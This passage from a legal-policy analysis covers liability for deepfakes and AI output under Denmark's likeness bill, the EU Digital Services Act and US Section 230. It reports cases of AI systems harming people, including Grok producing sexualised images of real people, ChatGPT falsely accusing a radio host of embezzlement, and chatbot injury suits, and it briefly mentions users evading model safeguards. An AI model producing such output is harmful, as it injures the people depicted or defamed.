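The difference in platforms' duties could matter a great deal. Section 52c is Denmark's version of Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes large content-sharing services directly liable for infringing material that their users upload. A service without a licence can avoid liability only if it made best efforts to get one and to keep out works that rightholders had identified. It must also remove material promptly after a report and make best efforts to stop it from being uploaded again.

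A singer could therefore give a video platform the details of a fake song and expect it to block new uploads. The nurse has no such right under section 73a and would have to report the video once it was up. Even for the singer, the duty would work much better against copies of a known fake than against new fakes, because software can match an upload to a file it already has, but a new imitation of a voice does not match any existing recording.

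The ministry allows collective licences because it expects people to use imitated performances on such a scale that asking each performer for permission would be impractical. It excludes ordinary people's likenesses because these are closely tied to personality. This may explain the difference in licensing, but it is a weak reason for giving ordinary people less protection from platforms. The nurse needs platforms to act before publication more than a singer does, because a single upload can get her fired within hours, while a singer may lose sales gradually to a series of fake songs.

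### Hosts

Both new rights are meant mainly to trigger hosts' duties under the Digital Services Act. The Act's notice-and-action procedure requires hosts to consider and act on reports of illegal material, but the Act leaves much of the definition of "illegal" to national law. A report must explain precisely why the material is illegal, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service.

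Section 73a would make that explanation much easier for the nurse. She would have to explain only that the video is a realistic fake of her and that she never agreed to it. The fake confession would be illegal even if she had stolen from her employer. Without the section, she would probably have to argue that the video is defamatory, and the host would have to judge whether she really stole.

The host would still have to work out whether the video is fake. Someone caught on camera could report a genuine recording as an imitation, and the host might not easily be able to tell. The machine-readable marks that the AI Act requires in AI output would help when the tool's provider complies. The host also cannot easily check whether the person consented, and it has to judge whether the video is satire long before any court does.

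The national regulator and the Commission can both fine hosts that fail to respond to reports of illegal content, as the 2025 political agreement published by Kulturministeriet notes. A host usually loses very little by removing one legal video, so in doubtful cases it has more reason to remove a video than to keep it. According to the agreement, the rules apply only in Denmark, so a video removed there may remain visible from other countries.

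Victims can also go to court, and the 2025 draft would let courts order the removal of an infringing copy from the "medium" on which it appears. According to the notes, media include social media and file-sharing services.

### App companies and developers

The app company in the nurse's case produces the video but delivers it only to the man, so it has not made anything available to the public. But a company whose chatbot posts its images publicly, as Grok has done on X, could well count as the publisher. So may an app that displays its customers' creations in a public gallery.

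Other app companies have at most an indirect reason to act. An app can protect its customers from liability under section 73a by putting a visible label on every video. This may appeal to customers who want to stay within the law, but a man who wants to deceive a hospital will choose an app without labels.

The draft act places no duty on the companies that make apps for producing fakes or the models behind them, although its notes begin with a warning that easy-to-use apps can quickly produce convincing fakes. The ministry consulted Facebook, Google, TikTok, Spotify and dozens of organisations for artists and the media, but no company whose main business is AI models. It expected the law to have only a limited economic effect on business.

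The draft extends section 84(2) of the Copyright Act to cover section 73a. Section 84(2) lets a court order the destruction or surrender of materials and tools that have mainly been used to make or use illegal copies. A general-purpose image model would not meet this test, because people mostly use it for other things. An app designed to imitate real people comes closer, but it is hard to argue that a tool which only makes imitations is a tool for infringement, because making an imitation remains legal and only publishing it breaches section 73a.

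The rule is more likely to apply to a narrow case, such as one where the man trains a copy of a voice model on recordings of the nurse and uses it only to run a fake account in her name. A court might order him to delete that copy, after considering whether the order is proportionate and how it affects third parties. But this would place no burden on the developer of the original model, so it would give the developer no reason to make the next model safer.

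### How the nurse would fare

The nurse has a strong claim that the man broke the law. The video is realistic, he cannot prove that she consented, and calling it satire is unlikely to help him because the notes list losing a job as an example of serious harm. A clear caption saying the video is AI-generated would improve his position. Anyone who then reposted the video without the caption would probably be in breach instead.

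She already has some remedies in criminal law. Danish courts can sentence someone to up to two years in prison for a serious and untrue accusation. After a conviction, they can order the offender to delete the material, or order someone else to do so if only that person has access to it. But victims usually have to bring these cases themselves, and a conviction takes time. The bill would mainly help her by letting her ask the social network to remove the video on the day she discovers it.

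That may still be too late to save her job, and her claim for lost wages is worth little if the man has no money. The bill gives her no obvious claim against the app company or the developer, so it would give a developer no reason to build the filter from the earlier numerical example. The host would have a reason to answer reports, but not to search for fakes before anyone complains. The bill does nothing for the teenager, because his chatbot did not imitate a real person or publish anything.

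### Objections to the bill

The copyright professor Bernt Hugenholtz argued in an August 2025 blog post that the Danish plan was the right idea in the wrong legal framework. That October, the minister received a written question about the problem, recorded by the Danish parliament (Folketinget, 2025). Copyright law traditionally helps people share creative work and earn money from it through licences, whereas this bill is meant to stop people from sharing. The minister was also asked why the ministry had linked the new rights to Article 17.

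The notes to the draft act give two reasons for using copyright law. Protecting ordinary people is closely related to protecting performers, and the Copyright Act already governs much of the material people use to make imitations. The ministry also wanted to rename the law the "Copyright etc. Act", because some of the new rights are not copyright.

Hugenholtz's objection still has some force, because people could transfer by contract their consent and the right to use the imitation later. An actor at the start of a career might sign a broad agreement and regret it. The right to withdraw consent helps, but general contract law would determine the consequences of withdrawal for the actor.

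Justitia, a Danish think tank, is more concerned about the limit on satire. According to another written question recorded by Folketinget, Justitia warned that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", which could leave satirists and critics of people in power unsure what they may publish. The questioner also asked whether the government had documented any cases of deepfakes threatening democracy in Denmark.

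The notes to the October 2025 draft define misinformation as untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could lead to danger or harm to others. This definition covers a lot of satire, so satirists would have to rely on the further requirement that the danger be specific and serious. As an example of the threat to democracy, Stampe has since cited hundreds of false posts about Greenland that misused the politician Karsten Hønge. The example suggests that political fakes are common, but not that they have changed what voters believe.

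The October 2025 version of the bill allows news organisations to show an imitation when this is a necessary part of reporting on current events, an exception that section 73a of the summer consultation draft lacked. It also leaves existing contracts unaffected. Neither change resolves Justitia's objection, because satire is not news reporting.

The European Commission sent its response on 3 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act*. Preiss (2026) reports in *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* that the Commission asked Denmark to revise the draft. The Commission thought the draft risked breaching EU rules, expanding platforms' liability and being inconsistent with the AI Act. Like Hugenholtz, it doubted that intellectual property law was the right way to protect personal characteristics.

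The objection about platforms' liability is stronger against section 65a, which covers imitated performances, than against section 73a, which leaves hosts' duties to the Digital Services Act. The ministry acknowledges in its notes that applying section 52c to imitated performances goes further than the copyright directive requires. A platform operating across the EU would have to follow that extra rule in Denmark.

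## The Digital Services Act and the liability of hosts after notice

The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for what its users post until the host learns the material is illegal. The host must then remove the material quickly or lose the protection. Denmark's likeness bill relies on this mechanism, as do many people elsewhere in the EU who want a social network to take down a deepfake. Keller and Barata, in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, say the Act provides both immunities and obligations. The immunities largely continue those in a 2000 directive on electronic commerce, but the obligations go well beyond it, and the heaviest apply only to the largest services.

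### The safe harbour and the notice

Article 6 covers services that store information "provided by a recipient of the service", normally a user. The host is not liable for that information as long as it does not actually know the information is illegal. A victim claiming damages can also defeat this protection by showing that the host knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once the host knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it. The Act's text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), does not set a deadline in hours. The host also loses the protection if the user was acting under the host's authority or control.

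Article 8 stops EU countries from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store or to search generally for illegal activity. Hosts may still search voluntarily, and under Article 7 they don't lose the safe harbour just for doing so in good faith. But a host that finds material and recognises it as illegal then has knowledge of it, so a host that searches has to remove more material.

Most hosts therefore learn about illegal material from reports. Article 16 requires every host to let anyone report illegal material electronically. The host's form must let people explain why the material is illegal, say exactly where it is, give their name and email address, and state that they are reporting in good faith. People reporting child sexual abuse material can leave out their names. The host must tell the reporter what it decided, and if it removes something, it must normally give the uploader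 its reasons.

A report counts as giving the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A host can easily recognise that an image of child abuse is illegal, but it often cannot tell whether a video is defamatory without finding out whether the accusation is true. In that case, the host can leave the video up and keep its protection.

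### National law decides what is illegal

The Act relies on other laws to define illegal content. Material is illegal if it breaches EU law or a member state's law that is compatible with EU law. The right to have material removed can therefore depend on the country.

Karttunen, in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, lists the laws that already apply to deepfakes, including those on data protection, defamation and image rights, and an EU directive on violence against women that covers sharing intimate deepfakes without consent. Someone shown in a sexual deepfake can therefore rely on an EU-wide standard, while the nurse in the fake confession has to rely mostly on her own country's law on reputation and image. Karttunen suggests the Danish plan may show the need for a new EU-wide category of illegal content, though some experts she cites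 would prefer that countries enforce existing laws.

If the nurse's only argument is defamation, her report may not give the host knowledge of illegal content in the legal sense, so a separate ban on imitations, like Denmark's, would help her.

### Duties of the largest services

Articles 34 and 35 apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on risk, these services must assess the "systemic risks" they create. These include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to minors or to people's physical and mental well-being. The services must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Article 35's suggestions include redesigning the service and prominently marking realistic fakes.

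These duties apply whether or not anyone has reported the content, so they can require prevention, which Article 6 cannot. For example, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission criticised Meta's handling of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated imitations of public figures. It wants Meta to verify who is behind advertisements and to detect scams proactively. Meta can still contest the findings.

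Advertisers are paying customers, and a platform can check them before it shows their ads. Requiring the same checks for every user's posts would come much closer to the general monitoring that Article 8 prohibits. The Meta case is therefore weaker evidence that the Commission could require a social network to screen for videos like the nurse's.

The European Commission can fine the largest platforms and search engines up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. It had issued three fines by early November 2026, according to its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*. It fined two shopping platforms, AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million), and fined X €120 million for unrelated transparency failures.

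Victims can seek compensation under Article 54, but only for losses caused by a company's breach of the Act. The article also mentions only "recipients of the service", so the nurse may not qualify if she has never used the social network, although national law could give her a separate claim. If the host responds properly to her report, it has probably not breached the Act, however much harm the video has already done her.

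### Whether an AI company can be a host

A chatbot's operator would benefit greatly if the safe harbour in Article 6 covered the chatbot's answers. Article 6 protects the storage of information that a user provided, but the company's model produces the answers. The argument for including them is that the user supplies the prompt, and sometimes a photograph, and the system only processes them.

A related question in German courts is whether the company or the user is responsible for an output. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a collecting society for songwriters and music publishers sued over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. According to the law firm CMS, OpenAI argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible. In November 2025, the Munich court LG München I (2025) rejected this argument and held OpenAI liable because it controlled the outputs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the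 Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that OpenAI had chosen the training data and built and run the system. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before a higher court in Munich.

The Munich court held that control can pass to the user when the user provokes the output, but that simple prompts are not enough. In the fake confession, the man chose the nurse, the crime and the words, so the app company could argue that he controlled the output. The chatbot company would have more trouble arguing this about the teenager in the other example, who was having a conversation and did not ask for anything illegal.

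A Hamburg court reached a similar conclusion about false statements in September 2025, when it issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, the developer of Grok, at the request of the campaign group Campact. Grok had posted on X that taxpayers funded Campact. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement, so xAI could not claim to be a neutral carrier of someone else's words.

Neither case directly decided whether Article 6 covers generated answers, but both make it harder to argue that it does. Copyright can also affect a developer's decisions before it has a product. In July 2026, LG München I (2026) ordered the music company Suno not to copy certain songs to train its model, even in the United States, and set a penalty of up to €250,000 per breach.

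An AI company can still be a host for part of its business. For example, a video-generation app might let customers publish their videos in a gallery. The company then stores the videos at the customers' request, even though its own software made them. It might claim protection from liability for storing a video but not for generating it. It is unclear how a court would separate the two.

The European Commission announced in August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine under the Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This brings ChatGPT under the Act's strictest duties without classifying it as a host, and OpenAI must comply with these additional duties by January 2027. The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million monthly search users in the EU and does not give the chatbot's answers a safe harbour.

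Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is unsettled how far the duties extend to ordinary conversations. They think the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. If so, the Act could require OpenAI to consider the effects of long conversations on vulnerable teenagers, a duty the operator of a small companion app would not have.

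### Russmedia and data protection

In *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a host can be held responsible despite the safe harbour. An unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

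The marketplace had done what a pure notice system would require. But the Court held that it was a "controller" of the woman's personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes. It therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser was the person described. If not, it had to refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser could show that the person had explicitly consented or that another legal exception applied. It also had to take security measures against copying.

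The Court held that the hosting safe harbour did not excuse the marketplace from these duties, and that the duties did not amount to general monitoring. The case concerned the 2000 directive, but the Digital Services Act keeps a very similar safe harbour and leaves the GDPR intact.

The second part of that reasoning is hard to accept in practice, because a marketplace cannot find the advertisements that contain sensitive data without examining the others too. It is also unclear how far the judgment applies to social networks, which carry far more material and don't usually publish it as advertising. If it does apply to them, hosts would have a reason to stop some deepfakes before publication, and anonymous posting would become harder.

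### Grok's sexualised images

The developer, deployer and host in the Grok case were linked companies, so the case tests what the Act can achieve when one business could take nearly all the precautions. On 29 December 2025, xAI launched a feature for editing images with Grok, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). X users could apply it to photographs other people had posted, which led to the sexualised images described earlier. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images within days, as LexisNexis (2026) reported.

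On 9 January, X made its first major change, limiting Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* notes that people could reportedly still use similar tools elsewhere, including on Grok's own website. Fewer people could now make the images on X, but a paying user could presumably do as much harm as before. xAI later told a Dutch court that it had introduced strict safeguards by 20 January.

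The European Commission opened its investigation into X's handling of Grok's risks on 26 January. The alleged breach is mainly a failure of prevention, so the Commission could fine X even if X had removed every reported image.

X's earlier risk reports may hurt its defence. Vergnolle found that they treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting access. In one report, X acknowledged that people who share child abuse material work hard to evade controls, but still rated the material's spread on its platform as low risk.

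Opening the case also took it away from national regulators, as the Commission's background text in IT-Online explains, but national courts could still act. In February 2026, Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, asked an Amsterdam court for an urgent order, and the court ruled on 26 March.

*The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) describes a ruling against X and xAI. The companies said that their filters now rejected illegal requests, but Offlimits produced screenshots showing that Grok could still make sexualised images from photographs of real people. The court held that the GDPR and Dutch criminal law required both companies to prevent unlawful outputs, even though users wrote the prompts.

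The court banned the companies from making or distributing images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit permission. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform as long as people could misuse it this way. Each day of non-compliance would cost €100,000, and PPC Land reports a cap of €10 million for each of three companies. Offlimits' lawyer reads the order as applying to images of Dutch people wherever the tool is used, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*.

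Notice and action would have removed one image at a time and left the tool running. The Amsterdam court instead ordered the companies to fix the tool or withdraw it from X, and made them show that their safeguards worked. But the order was preliminary and did not award damages to anyone in the images.

In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the Grok deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law (BNN Bloomberg, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). The next day, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on Grok.

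In July, the Commission accepted corrective measures from X. According to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), these concerned the earlier €120 million fine, not Grok. The Commission's enforcement list showed no findings in the Grok case as of 6 November, and Vergnolle was still waiting for an outcome on 3 December.

A delay of ten months is not unusual. Going by the dates in its own list, the Commission took about 19 months from opening proceedings to fine Temu, 24 to fine X and 28 to fine AliExpress. At that pace, a fine over Grok would come between August 2027 and May 2028. The Commission could also end the case by accepting binding promises from X. Vergnolle argues that if the Act cannot produce meaningful consequences for child abuse images, it will do worse with more contested harms such as disinformation.

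### What the Act rewards

The image model from the earlier numerical example caused 1,000 of harm a year without precautions. Suppose that 700 of this occurs before anyone reports the images and 300 afterwards. If national law makes the host liable for illegal material that it knowingly leaves up, a host that ignores reports could owe 300, so it would gain by spending up to that amount on removing images promptly. Under Article 6, it has no financial reason to prevent the other 700.

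The developer's filter would cost 150 and prevent 800 in harm. But a developer that is not a host or a very large service owes nothing under the Act, with or without the filter. The host could pay for the filter, but it would now save at most 240, because the filter prevents 80 percent of the 300 in harm that the host is responsible for. A deal is still possible in principle, but much less attractive than under strict liability.

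Articles 34 and 35 partly correct this for the largest platforms. X can be fined for launching an unsafe tool, but a separate company that makes the same tool and sends the results privately to its customers faces no such fine. This could encourage a platform to buy AI tools instead of building them, although it would still have to assess the risks of any tool it adds to its service. The maker's duties come mostly from other laws, including the EU's new ban on AI nudification apps.

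The Act only partly corrects a host's tendency to remove lawful posts when in doubt. The uploader can challenge the removal and may seek compensation under Article 54, but few posts are worth a lawsuit.

### The Act and the fake confession

Suppose the man posts the video on a large social network at eight in the morning. The hospital sees it at ten and dismisses the nurse at noon. She reports it at one, and the network removes it at three. The network keeps its safe harbour and owes her nothing under the Act. Had it ignored a clear report for a week, she could have sued under national law, but only for the harm that the extra week caused, which would not include the loss of her job.

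She can still seek compensation from the man. A court can order the network to hand over information that identifies him, if national law allows it. The Act gives her no claim against the app company or the developer, since neither stored the public copy.

Data protection law may offer her more. If a court treats the network as a controller, as in *Russmedia*, she can seek compensation under the GDPR whether or not she uses the network. But the duty to check material before publication in *Russmedia* applied to special categories of data, such as information about someone's sex life. The GDPR deals with criminal offences in a separate article, so a false confession to theft may not trigger the same duty, and the nurse would have a stronger claim if the deepfake were sexual.

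## Section 230 and immunity for hosts in the United States

American hosts are usually not liable for what their users post, even if they leave it up after a victim reports it. Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, gives them this immunity. It is much broader than the EU's safe harbour, which a host can lose by ignoring a well-founded report. But it covers only material that comes from someone else, so it may not protect a company whose own AI produces the harmful words or pictures.

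### What a defendant has to show

The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". To be immune, a defendant must therefore meet three conditions. It must provide or use an online service that many people can reach, which is easy for a social network and probably for a chatbot. The victim's claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information must have come from somebody else.

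The third condition causes most of the difficulty with AI. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company that helps create a post can therefore lose its immunity even if a user created most of it.

The immunity also protects users. People who repost the nurse's fake confession are passing on somebody else's information, so they are generally immune unless they add defamatory statements of their own. Under Denmark's bill, each of them would apparently be in breach.

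A separate provision protects hosts that remove objectionable material in good faith. Congress was responding to two New York cases. In 1991, a court held that an online service that did not review its content was liable only for what it knew or had reason to know. In 1995, another court treated a service as a full publisher because it moderated content, which gave hosts a reason to stop moderating. Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 with Chris Cox, calls this the "moderator's dilemma", according to SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026).

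Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it, but it does not limit federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Since 2018 it has also had an exception for some sex trafficking claims. Appeals courts disagree about whether "intellectual property" includes state-law rights in a person's likeness. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it does. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in 2007 that the term means only federal intellectual property. The nurse's chances against a social network could therefore depend on where she sues.

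### No liability after notice

In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for shirts that joked about the attack, telling buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who was not involved. AOL removed the post when he complained, but new ones kept appearing, and at one point he got threatening calls about every two minutes. He sued AOL for negligence, arguing that a service that knows about a defamatory post should be liable for it, much like a bookseller who knowingly sells a libellous book.

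The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, ruled against him in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). It held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, and that deciding whether to withdraw a post is part of a publisher's work. Section 230 therefore barred his claim. The court also worried that hosts would delete whatever anyone complained about if complaints created liability. It reasoned that hosts that searched for harmful posts themselves would only gain more knowledge for victims to use against them.

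The first worry is a fair description of hosts' position in the EU, where they lose very little by removing a lawful post. But under the American solution, people like Zeran can sue only the original poster, and Zeran never found out who that was.

A host can still be liable for breaking a promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her. The Ninth Circuit held that Yahoo was immune from liability for failing to remove them, but it allowed her to argue that Yahoo had broken an employee's promise to do so. Hosts therefore have reason to be careful about what they tell victims.

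### Material contribution and recommendations

Many courts decide whether a host helped to create content by asking if it "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains the test through a case about the roommate-finding site Roommates.com. The Ninth Circuit held that the site was immune for what users wrote in an open text box describing the roommate they wanted, even if it was discriminatory. But the site had also designed its search and email systems to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether someone had children. It was not immune for those systems, because they contributed to the alleged discrimination.

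A host can also be responsible for material it did not write. In one case, a website paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records, which it then sold. The court held that the website had helped develop the information because it had paid for the records in order to make them public.

Recommendations are harder to classify. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that the platform had shown her. The Third Circuit held that TikTok's personalised recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. The court relied on a Supreme Court decision from the same year that treated some platforms' choices about what to display as their own speech.

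Most other courts have disagreed with the Third Circuit. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) cites a 2025 Fourth Circuit decision in Meta's favour, which the Supreme Court declined to review, and a New York decision from the same year. The New York court warned that removing the immunity for recommendations would expose platforms to almost unlimited liability. But if the Third Circuit is right, AI companies have a very weak claim to immunity, because a chatbot does much more than arrange other people's videos.

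### Whether the immunity covers AI output

The argument against immunity has four steps:

1. Section 230 protects a company only for information that someone else provided.
2. Anyone responsible for creating the information, even in part, counts as a provider of it.
3. A generative model produces sentences and pictures that did not exist before.
4. The company that runs the model is responsible for what the model produces.

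The first two steps come almost directly from the statute, so the dispute is about the other two.

Jess Miers, now a law professor, argued in March 2023 that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input". It produces nothing until a user writes a prompt, and it builds its answers from text that other people wrote. Courts had already protected services that process other people's words automatically. The Congressional Research Service describes the case of a man who sued Google because a search result wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case of indecency with a child. Google had shortened and reformatted the text, but the court held that this did not contribute to the alleged defamation. Two trial courts also protected search engines that suggested defamatory search terms.

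Defenders of immunity can also argue that a model is a neutral tool because it predicts the next word in the same way whether or not the result is lawful. On this view, step 3 may be true, but whatever makes an output unlawful comes from the user or the training data.

The case for Section 230 immunity is weakest when a model makes up a claim. A model that falsely accuses someone of theft may be combining ordinary words into an accusation that nobody has ever made. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out that people also speak by rearranging words they have encountered, and that this does not excuse them from defamation, as the Daily Journal reported in February 2026. Similarly, a court held that the data broker LiveRamp was a content provider of the files it compiled on people for sale, because it was partly responsible for creating them, according to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230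 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026). LiveRamp's files were not chatbot answers, but the case shows that drawing on outside data does not always make the result someone else's information.

Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley take a middle position, placing AI products on a spectrum between a search engine that retrieves text, which is more likely to be immune, and a "creative engine", which is less likely to be. This seems more accurate than a single rule for all AI, because a chatbot that quotes a news article has a much better claim to immunity than one that makes up a criminal record.

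Section 230's two sponsors, Cox and Wyden, both reject immunity for AI-generated content. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports Cox's view. Wyden told a conference in February 2026 that protecting AI companies from claims about such content is "not what 230 is all about". He had made the same point about Grok's sexualised images a month earlier, according to Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass*. The sponsors' opinions do not bind courts, which interpret the text that Congress passed.

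During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI can produce "content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", as GZERO Media reported. He took those verbs from Section 230's list of what protected software may do. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so it did not rule on his suggestion.

Miers replied to Wyden at the conference that AI also ranks material, curates databases and edits text without changing its meaning, all of which Section 230 has traditionally protected. A blanket exclusion of AI could remove that protection. In *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, the lawyer Graham Ryan predicts that courts will deny immunity to AI systems that materially contribute to content, and warns that these rulings could make the law less certain for other online services.

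Some legal scholars focus on what the user did. The article in Reason also covers users who get around a model's safeguards, and law professor Eric Goldman's view that a user and a model can create an output together. Shared authorship does not obviously help the company under Section 230, though it may seem fairer to the company, because someone who creates only part of the information is still an "information content provider".

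### What courts have decided

The most direct ruling came in March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors who had lost money on a Chinese penny stock said that scammers had made fraudulent Facebook advertisements with Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates text and images to promote an advertiser's message. The federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers, but held that "that language is still the creation of Meta" (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

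On the same day, the same judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about a very similar scam. The scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses to fake endorsements of certain investments. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements, but not that its AI helped write them. Together, the rulings suggest that Section 230 immunity covers spreading false content but not helping to write it.

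The *Bouck* investors still lost. In June, the judge held that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the case was really about securities fraud, and a 1998 federal law barred them from bringing it under state law. Another judge dismissed two related cases in July for the same reason. Goldman notes that plaintiffs often get past Section 230 and then lose on other grounds. The 1998 law would not affect the nurse, because her case has nothing to do with buying shares.

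*Bouck* is also a trial court's decision, so it does not bind other courts, and it concerns allegations that nobody has proved. The judge criticised Meta for relying on automated review of its advertisements, writing that giving the first check to software did not allow Meta to claim ignorance. Goldman thinks the judge should have considered more carefully when a machine can "know" something. If other courts adopt the judge's view, hosts could not avoid responsibility for obvious fraud by leaving the checks to machines.

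In December 2024, the federal court that later decided *Bouck* held that X did not lose its immunity by moderating with generative AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). This result is sensible, since losing immunity for using better tools to find harmful posts would give hosts a reason not to use them.

AI companies have not always claimed immunity under Section 230. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not raised it in a lawsuit over harm from its chatbot. OpenAI and Microsoft had not raised it in two early defamation suits either when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them in late 2023. The companies' lawyers may have expected to lose the argument, or they may have had better defences.

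### Defamation by a chatbot

One of those suits was *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. Walters sued in Georgia in June 2023. In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial and without relying on Section 230.

According to Quinn Emanuel, the court gave two main reasons. The first was that no reasonable person would have taken the answer as fact, because of ChatGPT's warnings. The second was that OpenAI had worked extensively to reduce false output, so it had not been negligent or acted with "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the risk that it is.

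The second reason encourages developers to test and improve their models, because doing so puts them in a better position when someone sues. The first encourages them to add a warning, which takes little effort. The journalist had seen the warnings and did not believe the answer, but a hospital that comes across a realistic video on a social network sees no warning from the app that made it. *Walters* is therefore less helpful to the app company in the nurse's case than it first appears.

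Immunity is harder to decide for AI summaries in search engines. In the other early suit, *Battle v. Microsoft*, a man said that Bing had mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has sued Google because an AI summary wrongly said that the state's attorney general was suing it. The companies can argue that these systems only summarise other websites, but if each website was accurate, the summary introduced the error.

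### Claims about design

Victims can also avoid Section 230 by suing over how a service works. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that the law does not shield companies from liability for activities unrelated to other people's content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a car crash that killed their sons. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and the parents said it encouraged young people to drive dangerously fast. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because the parents were suing Snap as a product designer. Snap could have removed the filter without changing or deleting anyone's messages.

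Thousands of people have since made similar arguments about social media addiction. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims about TikTok's addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). In Los Angeles, a young woman won a verdict against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. Meta asked the judge in June to overturn it, arguing that other people's content had addicted her, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some force, because a feed with no content would not addict anyone. But a feature such as endless scrolling keeps people watching whatever the videos contain, and a company can change it without evaluating the content of any video.

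In August, the Ninth Circuit allowed about 2,400 addiction suits to continue without deciding whether Section 230 barred them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. The court held that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it immunity. The company may therefore have to pay for a trial even if an appeals court later decides that it was immune. Four states were also due to take Meta to trial in August, demanding $1.4 trillion.

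In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope criticises this result because small services will face the same costs as large ones. Mike Masnick is harsher in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), writing that several years of court decisions have taken away much of the law's usefulness. A small host may not be able to afford a lawsuit, so an early dismissal can be worth more to it than an eventual victory.

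Design claims suit AI services well because a chatbot's operator can change the model, its safeguards and its rules for users in distress. Plaintiffs in the American chatbot injury suits challenge these parts of the service. A successful design claim gives the company a reason to act before harm occurs, which notice-and-action rules do not.

### Laws and bills that narrow the immunity

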